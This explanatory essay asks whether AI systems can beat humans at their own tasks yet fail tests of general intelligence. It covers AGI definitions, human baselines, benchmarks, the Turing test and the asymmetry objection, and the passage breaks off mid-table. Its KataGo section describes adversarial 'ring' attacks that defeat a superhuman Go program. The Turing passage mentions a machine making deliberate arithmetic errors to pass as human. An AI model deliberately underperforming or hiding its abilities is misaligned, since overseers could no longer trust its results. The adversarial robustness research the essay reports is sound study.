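# Can an AI system surpass humans at its own tasks and still fail a test of general intelligence?

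## What do "general" and "better than humans" mean for an AI system?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with roughly the breadth and level of ability of a human being. Researchers disagree about the details, and IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence* notes that there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. AI systems have outdone people at particular tasks for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. A system can therefore surpass humans at its own tasks and still do badly on a test of general intelligence. The meaning of such a failure depends on what the test's designers counted as general and which people they used as the human standard.

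In 1637, Descartes wrote that a machine might excel at some things and fail at others, in a passage quoted at the start of a section of François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The researcher Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper, but the usage that spread began as a book title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, and Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

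The term "artificial general intelligence" marked a contrast with narrow AI, which handles one kind of problem. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, from researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a slight on everyone else in the field, and points out that the narrow work later helped the field advance. Goertzel concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, since every system handles some kinds of problem better than others, which would make generality a matter of degree.

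### How well, and how many

A task is a piece of work with an agreed way of judging the result, such as translating a contract or winning a game of chess. A domain is a group of tasks that require similar knowledge or skills, such as law or mathematics. A system's capability profile is the set of its separate scores on a range of tasks or abilities. Its generality is the range of tasks or domains in which it reaches a stated level of performance.

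The definition includes a stated level of performance because breadth and level vary separately. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd gives Deep Blue as an example of a narrow but strong system and suggests GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as a general but weak one. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework also grades breadth and level separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a proposal to replace the framework's two grades of breadth, "narrow" and "general", with five.

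Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as a model's average score, between 0 and 1, on tasks drawn at random from a distribution. This average can't distinguish a model that scores 0.5 on every task from one that scores 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and add that two models with the same average may differ in where they fail, one on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They want evaluators to look at how success falls as difficulty rises. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, had already included difficulty in their definition of generality, which is comprehensive performance up to a given level of difficulty.

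The best-known informal definition of intelligence does not mention humans. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions by psychologists and other experts and summarized them in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with observations and a reward, which is a number that is higher when the agent is doing better. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, so almost any game, puzzle or exam can serve as an environment once someone has specified when it gives reward.

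Legg and Hutter's smallest example uses two 50-cent coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each alternative a quarter of the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round. If the coins strongly favour heads, a good agent learns this from the results and switches to "two". The definition thus requires an agent to do well in a wide range of environments and to learn what earns the reward in each. Legg and Hutter also preferred an absolute measure to something like an IQ score, which places a person relative to a group, because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the group would keep changing as technology advanced.

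### Three properties that tests call generality

An evaluator who calls a system general may have measured how many kinds of tasks on a fixed list it can do, how well it learns new tasks, or how reliably it handles variants of one task. A system can do well on any one of these measures without doing well on the others.

The most direct way to measure breadth is to write a fixed list of the domains that matter and score the system on each. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does this with ten domains. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), which sorts definitions of AGI into families, records the standing objections that no such list is ever complete and that a bundle of narrow skills might cover it without amounting to general intelligence.

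Chollet reserves the word "generality" for the ability to handle new tasks, including ones the system's developers did not foresee. A long list of skills is poor evidence of this ability, because developers can train a system for each one. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* adds that training on broad enough data can produce a passable imitation of learning. Adaptability and breadth of skill don't always go together in people either. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but can do very little of what the adult can do, so the child might score higher on a test of learning but would score far lower on a test of breadth.

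Reliability concerns how a system performs on a single task when the evaluator repeats or rewords it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times and computed the share of successes, p. Their consistency score is (2p − 1)², which gives 1 for five successes out of five, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. Five failures out of five also score 1, because the score measures only whether the outcomes match. They also had a language model reword every instruction five ways and divided accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.75.

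Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, reliability improved far less than accuracy did. It rose moderately on simulated customer-service tasks and hardly at all on open-ended assistant tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and one harness for each (the software around a model in a test, which sets its tools, its memory and what it sees), so the size of the gap could differ elsewhere. The results still show that a system able to do a task may not do it every time, so a profile built from single runs can't establish reliability.

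### Which humans?

The human baseline is the human performance an evaluator compares a system with. Evaluators use average adults, experts or the best living person, and "surpasses humans" means something different in each case.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) use something close to the average adult as the standard for comparison. They would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and give them the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI system. For each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, they would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would at least match the typical adult in the sample on every faculty.

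Most people would not score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which raises the share, but if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would still be only one in eleven. The adult who is average at everything is a statistical composite, and a system that falls short of it on some faculty may be in the same position as nearly everyone in the sample.

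Todd finds the comparison with randomly chosen people uninteresting for a different reason: employers hire specialists. Comparing AI systems with experts meets that objection, but "expert" baselines can represent very different levels of skill. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing AI experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of background reading. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the "expert baseline". This sets the standard some way above the typical expert, and more attempts per task would raise it further, because the best of ten attempts usually beats the best of two. Experts also do better on some topics than on others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, offers developers sample wording in which microbiologists average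 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivery mechanisms.

The best living person is the natural baseline in chess, where tournaments identify the champion. In other fields, the best person is hard to identify. A sample of volunteers is unlikely to include them, and Burnell and colleagues point out that the uncertainty around a sample's highest score is difficult to quantify.

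Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that most "human-level" claims compare AI with whoever was easy to recruit, often educated people in rich Western countries. They propose replacing the single human figure with a scale based on the whole world population. If a share p of humanity could solve a problem, its difficulty is −log(p). In base 10, for example, a problem that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can solve is at level 3. They fit the base separately for each ability. Such a scale can show that a system is above typical people but below the best on the same ability. Nobody has tested the world population, so Romero and colleagues had language models extrapolate from school assessments and other public test data, and the scale's accuracy depends on those estimates.

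*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. This is a fair objection to the phrase on its own, but a much weaker one to a claim that specifies the group, the tools and the time allowed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* treats details like these as capable of changing human scores.

### Three systems on five tasks

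The table below uses invented scores on a scale where the average adult gets 100 on every task.

| | Chess engine | Broad but mediocre system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 900 | 100 | 120 |
| Translation | 0 | 105 | 180 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 102 | 200 |
| Programming | 0 | 104 | 190 |
| Finding a room in an unfamiliar building | 0 | 101 | 40 |
| Average score | 180 | 102.4 | 146 |
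| Tasks on which it beats the other two | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tasks at or above 100 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 100 | 40 |

The chess engine wins if the standard is the highest average score, the uneven system wins if it is the best score on most tasks, and the broad but mediocre system wins if it is having no score below human level. The chess engine's average is the highest only because of its 900 in chess, and that score may not be comparable to a 180 in translation. If the evaluator caps every score at 100, so that superhuman performance earns no extra credit, the broad system also has the highest average, with 100 compared to 88 for the uneven system and 20 for the chess engine.

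Changing the human baseline reorders the systems again. Suppose an expert scores 150 on each task and the best living person scores 195. The broad system is the only one that matches the average adult on every task, but it doesn't beat the expert or the best person on any. The uneven system beats the expert on three tasks and the best person on one, and the chess engine beats even the best person at chess.

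Published definitions of AGI differ along the same lines. OpenAI's definition, which Todd quotes, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Geoffrey Hinton's is AI that is at least as good as humans at nearly all the cognitive things humans do. If the five tasks were the whole economy and the average adult were the baseline, the uneven system's four out of five would count as "most" and might or might not count as "nearly all". The system would fail a rule that allowed no score below human.

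### Moravec's paradox

The uneven system's strength in mathematics and weakness at finding a room fit a pattern that the roboticist Hans Moravec described in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, yet struggle to match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which has selected animals for seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard to people because they are bad at it. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) estimated that a person doing longhand arithmetic uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second, and that the same brain rewired as arithmetic circuits would outcompute early computers a millionfold.

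The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, replies that nobody has tested the claim against a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are too hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers set both groups aside as uninteresting, which leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and these are bound to look like a paradox. Object recognition was a standard example of a task machines could not do until deep learning transformed it around 2012. Moravec's pattern describes reasonably well where machines were weak in 1988, but it is a poor guide to where the low scores in a profile will be next.

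## Can a system beat humans at its own tasks and fail at others?

Deep Blue is the simplest example of a system that could beat humans at its own task, chess, and fail at others. Go programs took longer to beat the best humans. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, the first Go program dates from 1968, and programs had probably passed human beginners by 1987. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the top five players in the world, by four games to one. AI Impacts dates superhuman play to May 2017, after AlphaGo won another victory.

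AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It surpasses people in a looser sense than AlphaGo does, because no one can work out a protein's shape by reading the sequence. Biologists find the shape by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, which can take months or years. AlphaFold is faster and cheaper than these experiments but not more accurate, and they remain the standard for judging its predictions.

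Like Deep Blue, these programs can't attempt a task outside their field. A Go program would score zero on a translation test, as would any machine not built to translate, so we can learn little from such failures about a system that can attempt nearly any task. It also remains open whether these programs are superhuman throughout their own field.

### How a weak player beats the strongest Go program

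In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

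In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but couldn't see its weights. A player that always loses learns slowly, so the researchers started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved it on to later versions, and then to versions with more search.

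Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass early, which ended the game when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the adversary more points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

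They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. KataGo forms a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

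The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it convincingly in a match shown on the web page *Human games*. The adversary chose its moves as if its opponent were KataGo, so it was not at its best against a person. Even so, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. A rating that gives each player a single number, as chess ratings do, can't represent this circle.

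People can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring strategy without a computer's help, winning over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since repeated the attack against KataGo and four other Go programs. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes Pelrine as an amateur, while Wang and colleagues refer to a Go expert. Both descriptions fit a strong amateur, so the result may not extend to casual players.

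### The defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

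Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked newer versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, with a new program trained on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They made this change because KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might judge small groups correctly and large ones wrongly. With enough search, the new program played at the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals.

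The table shows how ring attacks fared against each version. The 27% comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' page of annotated games.

| Program attacked | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
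| KataGo, December 2023 | More training on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, retrained by Tseng and colleagues | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program by Tseng and colleagues | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defended versions of KataGo coped well with the attacks they had trained against but lost to newly trained ones. The new attacks differ in details that hardly matter to a human defender, such as the size of the ring or the pattern of stones inside it. They also took relatively little computing power to train. The attacker that won 42% of games against the nine-round defence used 26% of the computing power used to train its victim. Another, trained with less than 5%, won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found one attack that used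 no ring. It led the December 2023 KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

The defences made the attacks harder for people to copy, though not consistently. Pelrine took more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits with one kind of ring attack, but won at 4,096 visits with another kind after only two failures. The two-stone attack worked for Pelrine only when KataGo used a single visit, and several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

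KataGo beats the best people when they play in the ordinary way, but it loses to much weaker people who have studied its weakness. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had started saying "typically superhuman". The explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further in its title. David Wu, who first developed KataGo, called strong Go programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases, and his description fits these results best. Large rings rarely occur in human games, as *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* points out, so a test made up of ordinary games would nearly always miss the problem.

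The comparison of worst cases is uneven, however, because nobody can freeze a human champion and play thousands of games to find a flaw, and a champion who lost to a ring once would watch for the next one. Tseng and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing only whether an opponent can make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. KataGo fails this test even after training on many examples. An entry of "Go: superhuman" in a capability profile therefore describes average performance over positions, and a novice would handle some of those positions better.

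### Open problems and coffee mugs

A general-purpose language model can attempt almost any task expressed in words or pictures, so its low scores are more informative than a chess engine's score of zero. In 2026, such models scored very high on some tests, especially in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd recalls predicting a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

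Research problems, unlike benchmark problems, have no known answers. In June, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in the second round of a test called First Proof. That result was soon out of date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for one year was four. Counterexamples can be easier to find than proofs, but they made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

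Open problems set the strictest human baseline, because the best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve them. The count includes work by several AI systems and by mathematicians who used them, so it is not the score of any single model. It does show that AI can now solve mathematical problems that no person had solved.

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of much easier material, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Its 544 elementary prompts test 20 basic abilities, such as counting objects, doing simple sums and following strict instructions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The objects and rules are familiar, unlike those in the puzzles of ARC-AGI, which test how systems handle novelty. Rojas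 (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the prompts include an image and 228 are text alone. DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 private so that developers can't train on them.

The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one seed question and three variations, which change the wording, the objects or the layout and keep the underlying logic, as Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains. Kelly and colleagues use three main measures:

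- Pass@1 is the share of prompts that a model gets right on a single attempt.
- Family pass@4 is lenient, and gives credit for success within four attempts.
- Family pass⁴ is strict, and gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers out of 16.

The top five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, so none of them failed a family completely. On family pass⁴ they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, compared with 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

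Part of the drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. With a pass@1 of 97.8%, Astra would manage this only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time if its errors were independent and equally likely on every question. Its actual score of 92.4% is far higher, which means its errors cluster. It is reliable on the great majority of families and fails repeatedly on a few. Rojas warns that an error rate of a few per cent could compound until an automated task with many steps fails more often than not, but this assumes that errors fall at random. If they cluster, a job made up of steps that suit the model could run much longer than the warning implies, while a job that depends on a kind of step it often gets wrong could fail almost at once.

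Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31%, and miscounted objects another 23%. Only 58% of the prompts contain an image, so a prompt with an image was at least about twice as likely to produce an error as one without. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. The models had no access to code or web search, and a harness that let them enlarge part of an image might raise their scores.

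Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts about models' silly mistakes and wrote new seed questions of similar kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if such a failure would look absurd. Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox also applies here, because one can't estimate how common such questions are from a set selected for being easy for people and hard for machines. The five models were older ones, such as GPT-5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra wasn't used to select the questions, so its remaining errors are better evidence of a lasting weakness than the errors of those five models.

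### Did people take the same exam?

The human score that Faisal reports comes from an easier test. Four raters answered the seed questions, and the final set included only questions that at least three of them got right. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The selection rule removed questions that people find hard, so it probably raised this average.

The raters' 90.8% is comparable to the models' pass@1 scores of 96% to 98%, and by that measure the best models did better than the raters. It isn't a baseline for the 85.8%, because it involves no repeated attempts or variants. A person who slipped at random on 9.2% of answers would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. People's slips probably cluster, which would raise that figure, and anyone who saw the same question four times would remember their first answer. The best models fall short of perfect consistency on easy questions,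 but without a human score for whole families, the exam doesn't show that they fall short of people.

Movement is a larger weakness. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra again did best, but it failed 39 of 100 test episodes, compared with about 2% of elementary questions on a first attempt. People walk and handle objects far more reliably in their own bodies, but a fair comparison would have them steer the same simulated robot through the same controls, and some might do badly. The result is also evidence of the models' breadth, since a Go program could not have attempted any of the tasks.

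### What do developers build a general-purpose model for?

KataGo's own task is to win at Go, because its developer made it for that. It is much less clear which tasks are GPT-6.2 Astra's own. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, though few customers want that skill for its own sake. They then train it further on work such as programming, mathematics and conversation, and sell it as an assistant for whatever a user can type or photograph.

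If a model's own tasks are the ones its developers emphasized in training, they include mathematics but may not include counting coffee mugs. The model is then like a much broader Deep Blue, superhuman at some of the tasks it was built for and unreliable outside them. If its own tasks are everything users might reasonably ask, they include counting mugs as well as proving theorems, and a miscount is a failure within the model's own domain, like KataGo's trouble with rings. Controlling a humanoid doesn't fit either definition well, so 61 successes in 100 could be considered a poor score or a surprisingly good one.

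The second reading is closer to how people use these models, and it sets a higher standard. The maker of a chess engine can fairly say that nobody designed it to translate, but the maker of a general-purpose assistant can't excuse a failure at counting that way without advertising a narrower product. Users also get less warning of a language model's limits. A chess engine can't accept a contract at all, whereas a language model accepts a question about one and may give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Kelly and colleagues expect such inconsistency to leave people confused about where the models are worth using. Anyone who says that a broad model surpasses humans "at its own tasks" should therefore list the tasks before looking at the scores. Otherwise they could count whatever the model does well as its own tasks and exclude whatever it fails.

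## What is the asymmetry objection, and does it hold?

The asymmetry objection is the argument that failing a test of generality does not show a system to be weaker than humans at particular tasks, because AI may surpass them at many tasks before it is general. The asymmetry is between passing and failing. Suppose a test is conjunctive, which means that a system passes only by passing every part. A pass shows that the system reached the required level on each part, whereas a failure shows only that it missed at least one. The argument has five steps:

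1. A test of generality covers many tasks, and a system can fail it by falling short on a few.
2. A system that falls short on a few tasks may still surpass humans on the rest.
3. Failing the test therefore does not show that the system is worse than humans at any particular task.
4. AI reaches the human level on different tasks at different dates, and usually keeps improving afterwards.
5. AI will therefore surpass humans on most tasks before it matches them on all.

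Steps 1 to 3 are a logical claim about what a failure proves. Steps 4 and 5 are a prediction about the order of events. If AI reached human level on every task on the same day, the prediction would be false, but the logical claim would still be true.

The logical claim is only that failing the test does not prove weakness at a particular task. A failure still shows a shortfall somewhere, and readers can see where if the evaluator publishes the separate scores. A failure can also make weakness at a particular task more likely, by an amount that depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated.

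### Tests that only a human could pass

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, came close to the logical claim while proposing the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw that the test might be unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail to pass as a man because it thinks in a very different way. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well, which leaves open what it means when a machine fails.

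A machine that is superhuman at arithmetic would have to hide that skill to pass Turing's test. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing explains that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would expose it. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He did not predict the order in which machines would master different tasks.

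French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, stated the logical claim in a parable. The people of a Nordic island know of no flying animals except seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify a machine as flying if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail. The philosophers accept this, because they want a sufficient condition for flight and concede that failing the test "proves nothing". French thought that anything that passed the Turing test would likewise be intelligent, but that something extremely intelligent could fail because it didn't answer as a human would.

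French also argued that nothing could pass the test without having experienced the world as people do. An interrogator could ask both players to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or dry leaves as a hiding place, and compare their ratings with those of people polled the day before. The answers depend on associations people pick up over a lifetime, and French considered it virtually impossible to program them all. By the same reasoning, a being just like us but with eyes on its knees would eventually fail, although nobody thinks intelligence depends on where the eyes are.

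Later work has weakened this part of French's case. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) describes a simple algorithm with which a disembodied computer could answer such questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. They chose GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. But it tested GPT-4, an older model, so either the model or the extra time could explain the different result. In either case, GPT-4.5 passed a test of the length Turing had in mind without having lived a human life.

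Jones and Bergen's other results illustrate the logical claim. Participants picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 21% of the time. Both failed by about the same margin, although GPT-4o could translate and write computer programs and ELIZA could do neither.

### Who predicted the order?

Moravec (1998) gave an early picture of the order claim in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, where he compared human abilities to a landscape and computer performance to a slowly rising flood. In the passage, reprinted on the web page *AI: The Great Flood*, the water has already driven human calculators and record clerks out of the lowlands and reached the foothills. The peaks, which include locomotion and social interaction, would be submerged within another half century. In this picture, by the time computers match humans at the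 last of these abilities, they are far better than humans at the first ones.

Some of Moravec's predecessors expected that one great achievement in AI would soon lead to the others. Luke Muehlhauser's *What is AGI?* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1976 claim that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Computers had beaten the best chess players about 15 years before Muehlhauser wrote, but AGI still seemed decades away.

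Muehlhauser's example is a "Kludge AI", a system that combines the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Muehlhauser notes that individual people have a similar profile, but the Kludge AI would still lack general intelligence because it couldn't necessarily solve unfamiliar problems or transfer what it learned to a new domain. The example supports the logical claim but not the order claim, since a system that is superhuman at a few tasks has not surpassed humans at most.

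Muehlhauser leans towards a demanding test of AGI that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed, in which a machine must be able to do economically important jobs. An evaluator could list the jobs and set a vocational exam for each. Muehlhauser doubts that anyone could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. A good surgeon would fail the lorry driver's exam, but that wouldn't be evidence of poor surgery. So people, too, can excel at their own tasks and still fail a test of general intelligence.

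AI Impacts (2014) comes closest to stating the order claim directly. It argues that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at each mental skill, then in practice the first human-level machine will be much better than a human at many of them. It also warns that predictions about human-level AI may start to apply before any machine technically qualifies. AI Impacts says "many" skills, not "most", and bases the claim on the diversity of mental skills. It does not estimate how far apart the dates would be.

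Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also predicts an order, but for kinds of system. He distinguishes AI services, which perform tasks for a client, from AGI agents, which are single systems that combine general abilities and act in the world on their own. He expects high-level services to come first. He argues that even AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as chip design and benchmark development, none of which requires universal competence. Yet he also argues that a broad, integrated set of services, including the service of developing new ones, would constitute general artificial intelligence. His account therefore gives little support to the view that generality comes last. He expects generality to come late only within a single agent, and thinks such an agent may never be worth building.

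### The last task sets the date

The order claim has a simple mathematical core. List n tasks, and let Tᵢ be the date on which AI first matches the human baseline on task i. If AI doesn't lose abilities it has gained, it matches humans on the whole list at

G = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

AI reaches full generality only when it has matched humans on the last remaining task. That can't happen before the median of the dates for the individual tasks, by which point AI has matched humans on at least half of them.

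Suppose AI matches humans on five tasks, one each in 2022, 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2031. It matches them on a majority of the tasks by 2025, the median date, six years before it matches them on all five. In 2030, AI would still fail a conjunctive test, which requires all five, despite having matched humans on four. It would have received the same result in 2021, when it had matched them on none.

The latest date is also much more sensitive to a single hard task. If the fifth task slips from 2031 to 2040, full generality slips by nine years and the median stays at 2025. Adding a sixth task can delay full generality but never bring it forward, so evaluators with longer lists will tend to date general AI later even if they agree about every task. A definition that doesn't require every task avoids some of this. *AGI*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition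 as matching or exceeding humans on "the vast majority" of cognitive tasks. If four out of five is enough, the date in the example becomes 2026.

The derivation falls short of the order claim in two ways. First, it shows when AI would match humans, but the order claim is about surpassing them. In the example, AI would have to move past the human level on at least three tasks before 2031. That is likely for a task with plenty of room above the human level, such as Go, where AI Impacts puts only 14 months between AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol and superhuman play. It can't happen on a task that people already do perfectly. Second, the derivation permits ties. If all five dates fell in 2025, the median and the latest date would be the same, and AI would not surpass humans on most tasks before it matched them on all. The order claim therefore also needs the dates to be spread out, and whether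 they are is an empirical question that a definition can't settle.

A single system that does everything can't arrive before the last of the five dates. It may arrive later if the dates belong to different systems, such as a Go program and a translator, because someone still has to combine the abilities.

### Twenty tests at 95% each

How much we can learn from a failure depends on whether a system's failures tend to occur together. Suppose a new system has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 tests. It will pass 19 on average regardless of how its failures are related, but its chance of passing all 20 could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

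| How the failures are related | Chance of passing all 20 tests | Chance of having failed one given test, if the system failed the set |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 8% |
| Perfectly correlated | 95% | 100% |
| Every system fails exactly one test, equally likely to be any of them | 0% | 5% |

If a system has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. It is slightly more likely to fail exactly one (38%). To have a 95% chance of passing all 20, it would need about a 99.7% chance on each. If the results are perfectly correlated, the system passes every test or fails every test, so its chance of passing all 20 is still 95%.

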